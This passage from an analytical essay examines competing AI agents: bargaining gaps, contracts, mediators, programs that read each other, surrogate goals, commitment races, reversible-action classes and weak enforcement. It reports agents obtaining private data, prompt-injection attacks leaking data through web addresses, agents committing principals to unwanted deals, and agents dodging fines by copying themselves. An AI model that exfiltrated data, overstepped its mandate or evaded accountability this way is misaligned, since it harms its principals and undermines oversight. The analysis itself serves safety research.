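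People with weaker agents thought their deals were just as fair as people with stronger agents did, and their preferences barely reflected the gap either. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 preferred what Haiku got them, a split that could easily be due to chance. Baronchelli explains that people had no way to compare the deal they got with the one they might have got.

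This was a small pilot with volunteers from a single company, who had little reason to cheat each other. The gaps could be larger in a market where companies bargain against customers. Krier expects good agents to become cheap, just as a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's, and he suggests vouchers for people who can't afford one. But the Haiku users had agents too, so giving everyone an agent would not be enough if some agents were much better than others.

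People without an agent may do worse still. Baronchelli cites work by Laurito and colleagues in which AI assistants chose between comparable products, some described by people and some by language models. The assistants favoured the machine-written descriptions more than human judges did.

### A contract that changes the scores

Two agents in a prisoner's dilemma can use a contract to change their own incentives. Suppose they agree that whoever exploits will pay the other 3. The original scores then become these, with the Rust agent's first:

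| | Go agent restrains | Go agent exploits |
|---|---|---|
| **Rust agent restrains** | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| **Rust agent exploits** | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

As with a fine of 3, an agent that exploits a restrained partner earns 2 instead of 5. But under this contract, the money goes to the injured agent, which gets 3 instead of 0. If both exploit, the two payments cancel out. Restraint is now the better choice whatever the other agent does. Both agents have a reason to sign, since they would get 1 each without the contract, and neither pays anything if both keep to it.

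The contract works only if somebody can detect a breach and collect the money. If an arbitrator catches a fraction q of breaches, exploiting a restrained partner earns 5 − 3q on average, so q must exceed two thirds to deter breaches. If the arbitrator catches only half of them, the payment must exceed 4. Krier suggests automated escrow, in which software holds each side's money in advance. Agents could do better than governments here, because governments rarely hand a rival a deposit. Escrow also helps when one party expects to grow stronger, provided the deposit is larger than what that party would later gain by breaking its word.

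Experiments with learning agents suggest that binding agreements help them cooperate. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) let agents agree to binding transfers of reward before they played. They proved that if the agents can see everything that happens and have a rich enough choice of contracts, every equilibrium without empty threats gives the group the highest possible total reward. The agents also did better with contracts than without them in simulations of traffic, pollution and a shared resource. Fishing simulations by Huang and colleagues showed that language models have more trouble choosing good terms.

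### Handing the decision to a mediator

Agents can also let a mediator choose their moves. A mediator is a neutral program that acts for every agent that signs up, and it is usually designed to punish those that don't. In the prisoner's dilemma, it cooperates on behalf of both agents if both sign up. If only one does, it defects on that agent's behalf, so the other can't gain by staying out.

Punishment is riskier in the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other. If both swerve, each scores 3. If one dares to keep going and the other swerves, the daring driver scores 5 and the other 1. If neither swerves, they crash and each scores −9. If one driver signs up with a mediator that punishes by driving on, and the other driver dares, the driver who signed up would score −9 instead of the 1 they would have got by swerving.

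*Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) proposes a mediator that agents can choose to let act for them. Each agent that signs up names the move it would have made alone, and the mediator changes the moves of those agents only if none of them ends up worse off. If two agents that would have exploited each other for a payoff of 1 each both sign up, the mediator has them cooperate and they get 3 each. If only one signs up, the mediator makes the move that agent named, so in two-player games signing up is never worse than making the same move alone.

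The mediator raised total welfare in the paper's experiments, including a social dilemma among learning agents. But it needs every participating agent's payoff for each outcome, and an agent could gain by misreporting its own payoffs.

### Programs that read each other

Software agents can, at least in principle, show each other how they will decide, which people can't do even when they sign a contract. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each principal submits a program, and each program can read the other's code before it acts. He called a pair of programs a program equilibrium if neither principal could gain by submitting a different one.

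In the prisoner's dilemma, a very short program can secure cooperation if both principals submit it. The program compares the other program with itself, cooperates if they are identical, and defects otherwise. Each principal then gets a payoff of 3. A principal who switches to any other program gets at most 1, because the opponent's program defects. The arrangement needs no court, deposit or future meeting to enforce it.

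But each side must be sure that the code it reads is the code that will run, which probably requires a trusted host to run both programs. The principals must also submit identical text, because even an extra space would make the comparison fail and start a fight.

A later design by the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld does not require the two programs to have identical text. The program shows restraint with a probability of one in ten. Otherwise it simulates what the other program would do against it and does the same. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but the chain ends after about ten steps on average, and it always ends in restraint. Against this design, a program that always exploits would get 5 a tenth of the time and 1 otherwise, or 1.4 on average, so it would do better by showing restraint.

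This theory fits today's agents poorly. Their behaviour comes from billions of numbers that nobody can read the way they would read a contract, and from instructions their owners may want to keep secret. Simulating a rival's agent would require a copy of it, which companies would be reluctant to hand over. The method suits small programs better, such as one that holds a deposit or decides when to release a shared server.

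Agents that can read each other's code also still have to settle which good outcome to choose. Folk theorems show that such programs can support almost any outcome that gives each side at least what it could guarantee itself alone. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, use the game of Chicken to show why this can be a problem. The two drivers could toss a coin to decide who swerves, which would give each an average payoff of 3. But if each is confident that the other will swerve, each expects 5 and rejects the coin toss.

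Learning agents can get stuck in a similar way. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, describes experiments by Stastny and colleagues with agents that were trained separately, as agents from rival companies would be. Agents trained with a method called LOLA cooperated in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They often failed to cooperate in a game where two people want to go to a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. Both agents had learned to cooperate, but they had learned different ideas of what cooperation meant.

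### Aiming a threat at something harmless

Agents that can't agree on who should give way might still make their conflict less harmful, which is the idea behind surrogate goals. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed them in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named them in a 2017 blog post.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Bob, whose AI agent runs his business, and his competitor Alice. Alice threatens to spend $100 on negative ads about Bob unless he leaves the local market. Bob can instruct his agent to treat Alice burning $100 as exactly as bad as the ads. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing.

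Suppose leaving the market would cost Bob 200 and gain Alice 200, the ads would do 500 of damage to Bob, carrying out either threat would cost Alice 100, and Bob's agent gives in 60% of the time. If Alice threatens to run the ads, Bob loses 0.6 × 200 + 0.4 × 500 = 320 on average. If she threatens to burn money instead, he loses 0.6 × 200 = 120. Alice gets 0.6 × 200 − 0.4 × 100 = 80 on average in both cases, so she has no reason to object. The surrogate goal removes only the damage from threats that fail, and Bob still gives in to extortion as often as before.

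For this to work, Alice has to believe that Bob's agent will treat the two threats alike. If it gave in less often to threats to burn money, she would go back to threatening to run ads. The harmless threat also has to cost her no more than the real one. If they cost the same, she has no reason to prefer the harmless one, so Bob might make his agent slightly less willing to give in to threats of ads. That could backfire if Alice hasn't understood the arrangement and threatens ads anyway. Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that Bob also may not know how attractive each threat is to Alice, so he may choose a surrogate that she won't use.

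Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could follow such an instruction. They wrote 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help, each with a real threat and a matching threat to burn money, and sampled each model's answer 20 times. Simply explaining the surrogate goal in the prompt worked badly. Training a model on suitable answers worked much better, and so did a three-step procedure in which the model checks for a surrogate threat, rewrites it as the real threat it stands for, and then answers the rewritten version without seeing the original. The original is hidden because a model that knows the threat is harmless might be less inclined to give in.

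Researchers also tested for side effects, since an agent that hates burning money might campaign against art that involves burning banknotes. Across 1,216 situations without threats, the three-step procedure changed the models' behaviour by about 1% to 5%, compared with about 9% for training.

The tests used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are now several generations old. By default, even strong models of that time often gave in to pointless threats, such as spending $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, as readily as to real ones. Current models may well do better. A larger gap in the evidence is that nobody played the threatener, so the tests show that a model can treat two threats alike, but not that a threatener would believe this and switch to the harmless one.

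### Improvements that need no forecast

A surrogate goal is one kind of safe Pareto improvement. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduces the general idea with two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert. Each has appointed a commission to decide whether to send an army to claim it. If both send armies, they go to war.

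The governments don't know what their commissions will decide, but they can change the commissions' instructions. They tell the commissions not to raise an army, and to send only a leader if they want to claim the desert. They also tell them to treat a clash between two leaders as if it were as bad as a war.

| | Result with armies | Commissions' scores without armies | Real result without armies |
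|---|---|---|---|
| Both claim the desert | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland claims it | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia claims it | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither claims it | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same scores as before, so they should make the same choices. Only the result of a clash changes, leaving each country with 1 instead of −3. If war would have broken out half the time, each country gains 2 on average, and if it would never have broken out, neither loses anything. The main advantage over an ordinary settlement is that the countries don't have to agree on the odds or on what would be fair.

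Each government has to make its instructions depend on the other's. If Aliceland alone gave up its army, Bobbesia could invade and leave it with a payoff of −5. The argument also assumes that the commissions never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in their labels. People may find it hard to fear a quarrel between leaders as much as a war. An AI agent might be easier to instruct, but the tests of surrogate goals show that instructing one takes some care.

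*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) builds the same protection into programs that can read each other. Suppose one agent's program demands 50% of a server's time and another's demands 80%, so they would normally fight. Each program can include a clause that takes effect only if the other has one too. The programs then make the same demands as before, but instead of fighting they do something better for both, such as shutting down and asking their principals.

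Sauerberg and Oesterheld extend the idea with payments. In one version of Chicken, the drivers write "dare" or "swerve" on paper, and a binding agreement turns what they write into real actions and payments. The agreement leaves neither of them worse off, but all the gains go to the first driver. For example, when both write "dare", the first driver scores −6 instead of −9, while the second still scores −9.

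They also show how an outsider's bet could pay for an improvement. The drivers write down their choices but both swerve whatever they wrote, which gives them 6 in total. If both wrote "dare", they must together pay 24 to whoever holds a ticket, leaving each with −9, as in a real crash. They sell the ticket beforehand and split the price. A buyer who thinks each driver has a one in six chance of writing "dare" would value it at 24/36, or about 0.67, so each driver gains about 0.33 whatever happens. The drivers must not learn the price before they choose, and the buyer must have no influence over them, because in real life such a buyer would profit from provoking a clash.

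In 50,000 randomly generated games of each size tested, payments made safe improvements much more common and larger. Payments also tended to make it harder to agree on which improvement to use, since money lets each side push for a version that favours it.

### Why cheaper conflict might raise demands

The most serious criticism is that people take more risks when failure does less harm. If Bob knows that burning money can't hurt him, he has a reason to make his agent more stubborn. Suppose it now gives in to Alice's harmless threat only 20% of the time. She would get 0.2 × 200 − 0.8 × 100 = −40 on average, so she would go back to threatening to run ads.

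*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, published in April 2026, therefore predicts that each side will take part only if doing so won't encourage the other to demand more. It considers two tests. An agent passes the first if it makes the same demands whether or not its rival takes part. It passes the second, stricter test if it would also have made those demands had it never expected the rival to take part. The second is harder to pass because an owner who hears that conflicts have become less damaging can choose a tougher agent and leave no trace of the reason.

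It is also unclear what the new arrangement should improve on. Oesterheld has pointed out that even if everyone does better than under their usual strategies, this doesn't explain why they would choose improved versions of those strategies over something completely different. The programs with a special clause are partly an attempt to fix this by improving on any strategy the agents might have used. Outside experts at a February 2026 workshop told the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) that the field needed more conceptual clarification, according to CLR's *Summer Update 2026* (2026).

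Developers could also rule out these methods by accident. If an AI were forbidden to change its goals without human approval, it couldn't adopt a surrogate goal when nobody was available to ask. CLR suggests an exception for such cases, but a safe one would be hard to write because an agent could describe other changes to its goals as surrogate goals.

### Racing to commit first

In the game of Chicken, a driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can no longer swerve. The other driver then does best by swerving, so the first gets 5 and the second gets 1. When players can make unbreakable promises, whoever makes an aggressive one first therefore has the advantage. Researchers call the resulting rush to commit first a commitment race.

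Binding commitments become dangerous when the other side doesn't see them right away. In CLR's example, two AIs can each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource. Each does so before learning that the other has done the same, and the demands add up to 120%. In Chicken, if both drivers would otherwise swerve, committing blindly to drive straight gives a better expected result whenever the chance that the other driver is doing the same is below one sixth. If both drivers think the chance is that low, both will commit and they will crash.

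An AI could promise to demand 60% only until it sees an incompatible commitment. But a rival that knew about this clause could exploit it with a high demand of its own, so each AI might prefer a promise without the clause. Reading each other's code doesn't remove the problem either. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* notes that this transparency could make aggressive commitments more credible, and so more attractive.

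People are partly protected from this because they are bad at binding themselves. A government that has promised to fight can usually find an excuse to back down, but a program can be written without that option. A shared platform could reduce the risk by revealing all commitments at the same time and cancelling any that clash, although agents could still commit themselves elsewhere. Surrogate goals may be subject to a race of their own because, according to CLR, they arguably work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments.

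### Deals at somebody else's expense

The contract that solved the prisoner's dilemma would work just as well for two petrol stations that wanted to keep prices high. If "exploit" means undercutting the other station, a payment of 3 for each breach would deter it. When GPT-5.6 Sol broke its price agreement in the vending game, customers got a slightly cheaper drink, which a binding contract would have prevented. Courts normally refuse to enforce price-fixing agreements, but escrow software would pay out under one unless somebody had built in a check for price fixing.

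Some harmful terms arise without a contract. Baronchelli compares an AI agent to the representative in Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan*, whose authorised promises bind the person represented. He argues that people can authorise every deal their agents make without anyone authorising the going prices and standard terms that emerge from thousands of deals. He cites work by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, in which harmless-looking changes to the wording of pricing agents' instructions altered how far prices rose. A manager could approve such a change without realising that it would lead to higher prices for customers.

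Agents can also bind their own principals to deals the principals don't want. When the rewriting agents settled their clash with a tournament, they made a deal that two of the three users might have rejected. In Project Deal, an agent bought one man the same snowboard he already owned. That mistake did little harm, but a company whose agent signed an unbreakable supply contract after an equally short briefing would have to pay for the mistake.

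## Can competing agents be kept to actions that can be undone?

Agents will sometimes make bad deals and bad guesses. A mistake does less harm if somebody can reverse it, so one proposal is to let agents take reversible actions freely and make them ask a person before taking any others. Somebody then has to decide which actions are reversible.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort actions into five classes according to what the agent's principal could restore afterwards.

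| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing has changed | Reading a database | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | Putting back the exact earlier state | Saving a change in a code project's history | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further step, at a limited cost, to reach an acceptable state | Creating a database table | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
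| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Closing a browser tab that holds a draft | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing would be enough | Emailing a document to an outsider | Never act without explicit permission |

An action belongs to the class of its worst effect. A tool that nobody has classified normally counts as R4.

An agent's action can be undone exactly only if three conditions are met. First, a complete record of the earlier state must exist, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action. Second, the principal must be able to restore that state without anyone else's help. A principal might know from a log exactly which files an agent altered, for example, but lack permission to change them back. Third, no outside party can have seen, received or acted on the change.

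The classes measure how well an action can be undone, not how much harm it does. An agent that wiped a hospital's appointments could hurt patients even if a backup restored every entry an hour later.

### How well the classes work

Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI agents to other software. By their count, 333 of the tools change nothing. Of the other 203, they put 115 in R4 and only 31 in R1. If those labels are right, a rule that allowed only exactly restorable changes would block most of what makes agents useful.

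They then replayed 2,158 recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to see where their system would have stopped it to ask for approval. Some runs contained attacks that used hidden instructions to try to take over the agent. In 29 cases, they could link a successful attack to a particular action. Their system would have stopped all 29, while a simpler rule requiring approval before any action that changes something would have stopped 18.

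All 11 extra cases depend on how the system treats reading web pages. A web address can carry data, so an agent that opens a page on an attacker's site can give away whatever it puts in the address. Once an agent has read any data, the system treats a visit to an unapproved site as a possible leak. When Waghmare and Sufi counted such visits as ordinary reading, the score fell back to 18. The result is therefore stronger evidence for watching for leaks than for the five classes.

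The extra protection added few interruptions, with 1,904 requests for approval in 1,209 harmless runs, compared with 1,895 under the simpler rule. But both rules interrupt often. Of the 770 harmless runs in which the agent completed its task, only 119 would have finished without a request.

The labels are not very reliable. Sufi reviewed 148 of the tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had suggested, and matched the original label for 75. He chose a higher class for 67 and a lower one for 6. Disagreement was greatest over R1, the class that lets an agent change things without asking, where he agreed with only one of the 31 labels. The two sets of ratings often differed over whether an outsider might have seen the change and who would be able to reverse it, and both questions are harder to answer when rivals share a system.

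A label can also be right in one setting and wrong in another. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs containing unsaved drafts, then reopened them. A draft in a plain text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, while a draft in a richer editor was lost in all three.

### Changing course halfway

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, use a similar classification for a different problem, in which a user changes their mind while an agent is working. They class each action as idempotent (here, changing nothing outside the agent), reversible, compensable or irreversible. They point out that software can always restore an agent's memory to an earlier point by deleting what came later, but can only partly restore the world.

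The method returns the agent to the point just before the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instructions. In one test, an agent had taken nine steps towards planning an indoor dinner when the user asked for an outdoor barbecue instead. The agent kept eight steps, compensated for the ninth and replanned the rest.

On average, this method threw away 0.78 completed steps per run, while starting again from scratch threw away 11.41. The results scored about the same, 3.07 and 3.17 out of 5 respectively. These tests used simulated tools and mostly an old model, DeepSeek-V3, so the savings might differ in real work.

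Zhai and colleagues also prove that no planning method can avoid the work of compensating for an action that conflicts with the new instructions. This follows almost directly from their definitions. A more capable agent still can't unsend an email, so reducing this work means changing the tools, for example by adding a way to cancel, or moving the irreversible steps to the end.

The two classifications treat email differently. Zhai and colleagues call a sent email compensable because the agent can send a correction, while Waghmare and Sufi put messages to outsiders in R4, a stricter label. A colleague who receives a correction will probably ignore the original, but a competitor who has read your lowest acceptable price will still remember it, so the stricter label is safer between rivals.

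### Penalties for side effects

Researchers worked on this problem before language models could use tools. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to earn a reward, and it may cause damage that the reward doesn't cover. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna et al., 2018) proposes deducting points whenever the program's action makes other situations harder or impossible to reach.

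Suppose a robot gets 10 points for delivering a box, and the shortest route breaks a vase. Taking a detour loses 2 points. The vase is intact in half of all possible situations, so breaking it puts half of them out of reach. If the penalty for losing access to every situation is 10 points, the penalty for breaking the vase is 5. The short route then scores 5 and the detour scores 8.

The penalty compares the new situation with a baseline. If the baseline is the starting situation, the robot has a reason to stop people from changing anything, even by eating their own lunch. The stepwise version compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, so the robot isn't penalised for what others do.

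*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) describes another method, attainable utility preservation, which penalises changes that reduce the program's ability to achieve a range of other goals.

Both methods measure what an agent itself can still do, so they are poorly suited to conflicts between agents. An agent that locks its rivals out of a server can remove the lock at any time, so it has lost no options and may receive no penalty. A version for competing agents would have to measure what the other agents can still do.

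### What nobody can take back

Disclosure is the clearest example of an action that cannot be undone. OpenAI's agents obtained private data from Hugging Face in July, and restoring every server from a backup would not have made that data private again.

A refund can reverse a payment, but not what people did because of it. A supplier may already have bought materials or turned away another customer. Approval therefore has to come before the payment, and *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) warns that some checks come too late. It examined 63 public papers and documents about AI agents. Of these, 40 clearly showed tool use, but only 6 made clear where somebody could step in, and only 2 clearly covered recovery. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 435 works related to agents that keep information between tasks, and found more attention to storing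 and retrieving that information than to controlling it or recovering from errors in it. Some systems may have recovery features that their makers haven't described.

Undoing one party's action can also destroy another's later work. Waghmare and Sufi tested this by applying an agent's edit to a file, then a second writer's change to a different paragraph. Undoing the agent's edit by restoring a saved copy of the file erased the second writer's work every time. A more careful method removed only the agent's edit, and when both had changed the same line, it stopped and left the file unchanged.

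The damage was harder to detect in the database test. The agent created a table, another user added a row to it, and deleting the table returned the database to exactly its original state. A check that compared the database before and after would have reported success, even though the other user's row was gone. In a third test, a standard command for undoing the latest change to a project removed a colleague's newer change from the project's history and left the agent's change in place.

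Competing agents would constantly undo each other's work. In the program-rewriting experiment, an agent that restored its own version removed the other agent's changes, and the other agent could do the same in return. If every agent keeps copies, each step in such a fight can be reversed, but the agents still lose the hours they spend on it.

### Safe steps that combine badly

Two agents can cause irreversible harm through actions that each seem easy to reverse. Suppose one agent moves a customer list into a shared folder, and another agent, with no information about the list, makes the folder public. Either change alone is harmless and takes seconds to reverse, but together they publish the list.

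Backups can fail in the same way. Suppose there are two copies of some records, and any agent may delete a copy if another exists. Two agents check at the same moment, see two copies, and each delete a different one. Either deletion alone would have left a complete copy, but together they leave none.

Database researchers call this pattern write skew. *Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from programming. One agent sees that nothing uses a setting and removes it, while another sees the setting and writes code that relies on it. They edit different files, so the software that combines their work finds no conflict, and the program breaks. The damage can be repaired if somebody notices in time.

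Undoing a change also gets harder as other changes build on it. Suppose each change has two new changes built on it in the following hour. After three hours, undoing the original change means also undoing 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 others, many of them probably belonging to other principals. An action that could be undone at first can therefore become irreversible even if the agent does nothing more.

Checking one action at a time misses all this. *POLAR* (Kang et al., 2026) partly addresses the problem by searching for a series of steps that would reverse everything an agent has done, then adding up what would still be lost. For example, if each of ten bookings costs 5 to cancel, no single fee seems important, but canceling all ten costs 50. The search would have to include the other agent's steps, though, to catch the published customer list.

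It is hard to know how often agents damage each other's work by accident. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, gave agents pairs of requests that needed different changes to the same code but could both be met. One Claude Opus 4.8 agent with both requests met them 62% of the time. Two agents with one request each, working in parallel without knowing about each other, met both 16% of the time. Telling them that another agent existed made little difference. When agents took turns, they met both requests about half the time.

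Other evidence is more reassuring. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) tested three coding tools and found that only Claude Code's own editing function refused to overwrite a change made since the agent last read the file. Yet the change survived in all 99 valid runs with real models, because the agents reread the file or added their text at the end. The agents took more care than their tools required, but an agent rushing to beat a rival might not.

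### Holding changes back

The simplest protection is to give each agent a private copy of the work and combine the results later. In *Aegis OS* (2026), three coding agents changed different parts of one file. Only the last agent's change survived when they all wrote to the file directly, but all three changes survived when each agent had a separate copy. The combined result still needs testing, because software that compares only lines of text can merge two edits into a program that doesn't run.

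Private copies work well for code but not for emails or payments. *Cordon* (2026) proposes holding such actions back until the system has checked the whole task. An agent could draft six emails and prepare a payment, and nothing would leave the system if the check failed. Once the actions are released, the system can only record them and try to compensate for them.

Mraz and colleagues want outside services to support this too, for instance by treating a booking as tentative until the agent confirms it. Tentative bookings can still hurt others. The assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town could cancel all but one an hour before dinner. It would be back where it started, but the restaurants might not fill the tables. A short time limit on each hold, or a small charge for it, would reduce the problem.

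When an agent can't hold back an action, it can prepare to compensate for it. Database designers have done this since the 1980s with sagas, which split a long job into steps and pair each step with another that compensates for it. If an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car, and then can't get the conference ticket, the software cancels the three bookings in reverse order. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) adapts the idea to AI agents. It criticises an earlier system for relying on the language model during recovery, when the model can also make mistakes.

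Sagas are harder to use when several agents act at once. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that reversing one agent's steps may require coordination with the others. A company can arrange this coordination among its own agents, but a rival has little reason to help and may prefer that the mistake is not undone.

### The value of waiting

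Some irreversible actions are worth taking, but their timing matters. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied this for land that a developer could build on now or later. Building destroys the wilderness permanently, but a developer who waits can still build later and may learn in the meantime what the wilderness is worth.

Suppose an irreversible action gains an agent 10 with probability 0.7 and otherwise loses it 20. Acting now yields 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average. Waiting reduces the payoff by 1 but reveals what the result would be, so the agent acts only if the result is good. Waiting therefore yields 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6 on average. An agent that compared acting now only with never acting would act now, and would get 5 less on average than by waiting.

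*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) shows that being able to decide after learning is never worth less than having to decide beforehand. In the example, the average value is 7 with the information and 1 without it, so being able to decide later is worth 6. Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as the delay itself loses less than 6.

The argument for waiting depends on the action being irreversible. If you could undo a bad result and lose only 2 instead of 20, acting now would be worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 2 = 6.4, slightly more than waiting. A good undo function can therefore save time as well as limit damage.

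It also assumes that the information will arrive whether or not you act, as Fisher and Hanemann (1985) point out in *Quasi-Option Value*. If you can only find out by trying, waiting teaches you nothing, and a small, reversible trial would be better than either waiting or committing fully.

### When a rival might go first

Competition can remove the benefit of waiting. If there is a chance q that a rival acts while you wait and leaves you with nothing, waiting is worth 6 × (1 − q), which falls below 1 once q is more than 5 in 6. This assumes that you avoid the loss from waiting if the rival acts first. If you take that loss either way, the threshold is 5 in 7.

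Asking a person for approval also means waiting. An owner may accept the delay when rivals are slow or face the same rule, but switch off the approval requests when rivals are fast and don't face it. So limits on irreversible actions are hardest to keep in a race, where mistakes are also more likely.

Now suppose the rival faces the same choice. If both act at the same time, each has a 50% chance of being first, and the loser gets nothing. These are your average scores.

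| | Rival waits | Rival acts now |
|---|---|---|
| **You wait** | 2.5 | 0 |
| **You act now** | 1 | 0.5 |

If the rival waits, you do better by waiting too. This is a stag hunt, like the encounter between two suspicious agents. Waiting is the better choice if you think there is more than a 1 in 4 chance that the rival will wait, so a little reassurance would be enough to persuade you to wait.

A small rise in the chance of a good result, from 0.7 to 0.8, makes it much harder to keep both agents waiting. Acting alone is then worth 4, waiting together 3 each, and acting together 2 each. An agent that waits while its rival acts still gets nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both will act unless something binds them at the same time.

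Economists have found that competition sometimes makes rivals wait rather than rush. *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 1999) models two firms considering investment in competing research projects. In one equilibrium, one firm invests earlier than its rival because each fears that the other will go first. In another, both wait longer than a single firm would. *Strategic Real Option Exercising and Second-mover Advantage* (Dai, Jiang and Wang, 2022) finds that rivals wait too long when the follower benefits from what the leader does. Agents could also wait too long when the first to try a new service reveals to the others whether it works. The danger of a rush is greatest when the first to act takes everything, as with a server that can run only one program.

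### Does cheap repair invite fighting?

Like surrogate goals, easy repair could lead agents to take more risks because clashes would do less damage. A version of the game Chicken shows how serious this problem could be.

Suppose two agents each choose whether to hold back or push. If both hold back, each scores 3. If only one pushes, it scores 4 and the other scores 1. If both push, they clash and each scores −10. Each agent does better by pushing if the other holds back, and by holding back if the other pushes.

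Suppose also that nothing distinguishes the two agents, so they push with the same probability, p. This is an equilibrium only if both choices give an agent the same average score. Holding back scores 3 − 2p on average and pushing scores 4 − 14p, so p is 1/12. The chance that both push is 1/144, or about 0.7%, and each agent scores 2.83 on average.

Now suppose better backups reduce the loss in a clash from 10 to 1. Pushing is then worth 4 − 5p, so p rises to 1/3. Clashes happen 11% of the time, and each agent's average score falls to 2.33, so the better backups leave both agents worse off.

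| Each agent's score in a clash | Chance that each pushes | Chance of a clash | Each agent's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 1/12 | 0.7% | 2.83 |
| −1 | 1/3 | 11% | 2.33 |
| 0 | 1/2 | 25% | 2.00 |
| 2 | Certain | 100% | 2.00 |
| 2.9 | Certain | 100% | 2.90 |

Better repair increases the harm only up to a point. Once a clash scores more than the 1 an agent gets for giving way, both agents push every time, and any further improvement in repair helps them directly. If repair is nearly perfect, they do better than they did when clashes were most damaging. The danger is at intermediate levels of repair, which encourage agents to push but still leave clashes harmful.

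This result depends on several assumptions. The first is that the agents have no way to decide who should give way. The game has two other equilibria, in which one agent pushes and the other holds back. If both agents follow a convention, such as letting whoever arrived first keep the server, they never clash, and making repair easier does no harm. One agent then averages 4 and the other 1, so the convention should probably let them take turns.

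Easier repair leads to more clashes only if agents know about it and change their behavior in response. If each agent kept pushing one time in twelve, reducing the loss when both push from 10 to 1 would raise the average score from 2.83 to 2.90. Many clashes happen because neither agent knows that the other exists, and better backups can hardly encourage an agent to start a fight it doesn't know about.

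People take more risks when they feel protected. For example, motorists with anti-lock brakes drove closer to the car in front. This effect is usually small compared with the benefit of the protection, but AI agents might respond more strongly than motorists if they can calculate how much damage a clash would do.

Accidents are another reason to make clashes easy to repair. If faults cause clashes in more than about 5% of encounters, whatever the agents choose, the agents do better when a clash does 1 unit of damage than when it does 10, even though they push more often. Keeping clashes harmful as a deterrent is therefore a bad idea if the software is unreliable.

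The effect of a repair also depends on what it restores. In the example, better backups reduce the damage from a clash but let an agent that pushes alone keep its gain. If the injured agent could reverse that push and return both scores to 3, an agent would gain nothing by pushing and would still risk a clash, so both would hold back. The undo function would have to protect legitimate later work, or agents could use it to push.

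Finally, the scores count only the two agents' gains and losses. When the agents' loss from a clash falls from 10 to 1, clashes become 16 times as common. Customers who lose service in every clash would be worse off unless better repair also cut their loss per clash to less than a sixteenth of what it was.

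## Who could enforce limits on agents with different owners?

Even when a backup restores a deleted file, someone has to impose a penalty for the lost time, and no company or government controls all the agents that meet on the open internet. In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) imagine a hundred fishing boats that hear a radio warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the other ten get the catch. Fines and reputations give human captains a reason to turn back next time, but AI agents operate with "no harbourmaster, fines or reputations".

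### Why agents are hard to punish

By default, an AI agent meets none of the conditions that let a harbourmaster fine a captain. The boat has a registered name, the captain owns something worth taking, other people can see where the boat went, and the law determines who is responsible for it.

The most basic gap is that agents are hard to identify. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, point out that agents can copy themselves, split, merge and vanish, and that a "single" agent is often several running copies built on different models. They argue that the law needs both thin identity, which ties each action to a human principal, and thick identity, which would mark out each agent as a distinct and lasting unit. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) makes the same argument and compares thin identity to banks' know-your-customer rules.

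Copying also weakens punishment. Suppose cheating earns an agent's owner 10 and a marketplace catches half of all cheats. A fine of 20 would be enough to deter it. But an owner who can abandon the agent and start a new copy for 1 will never pay the fine. Cheating then earns 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 9.5 on average, and even perfect detection would only reduce that to 9.

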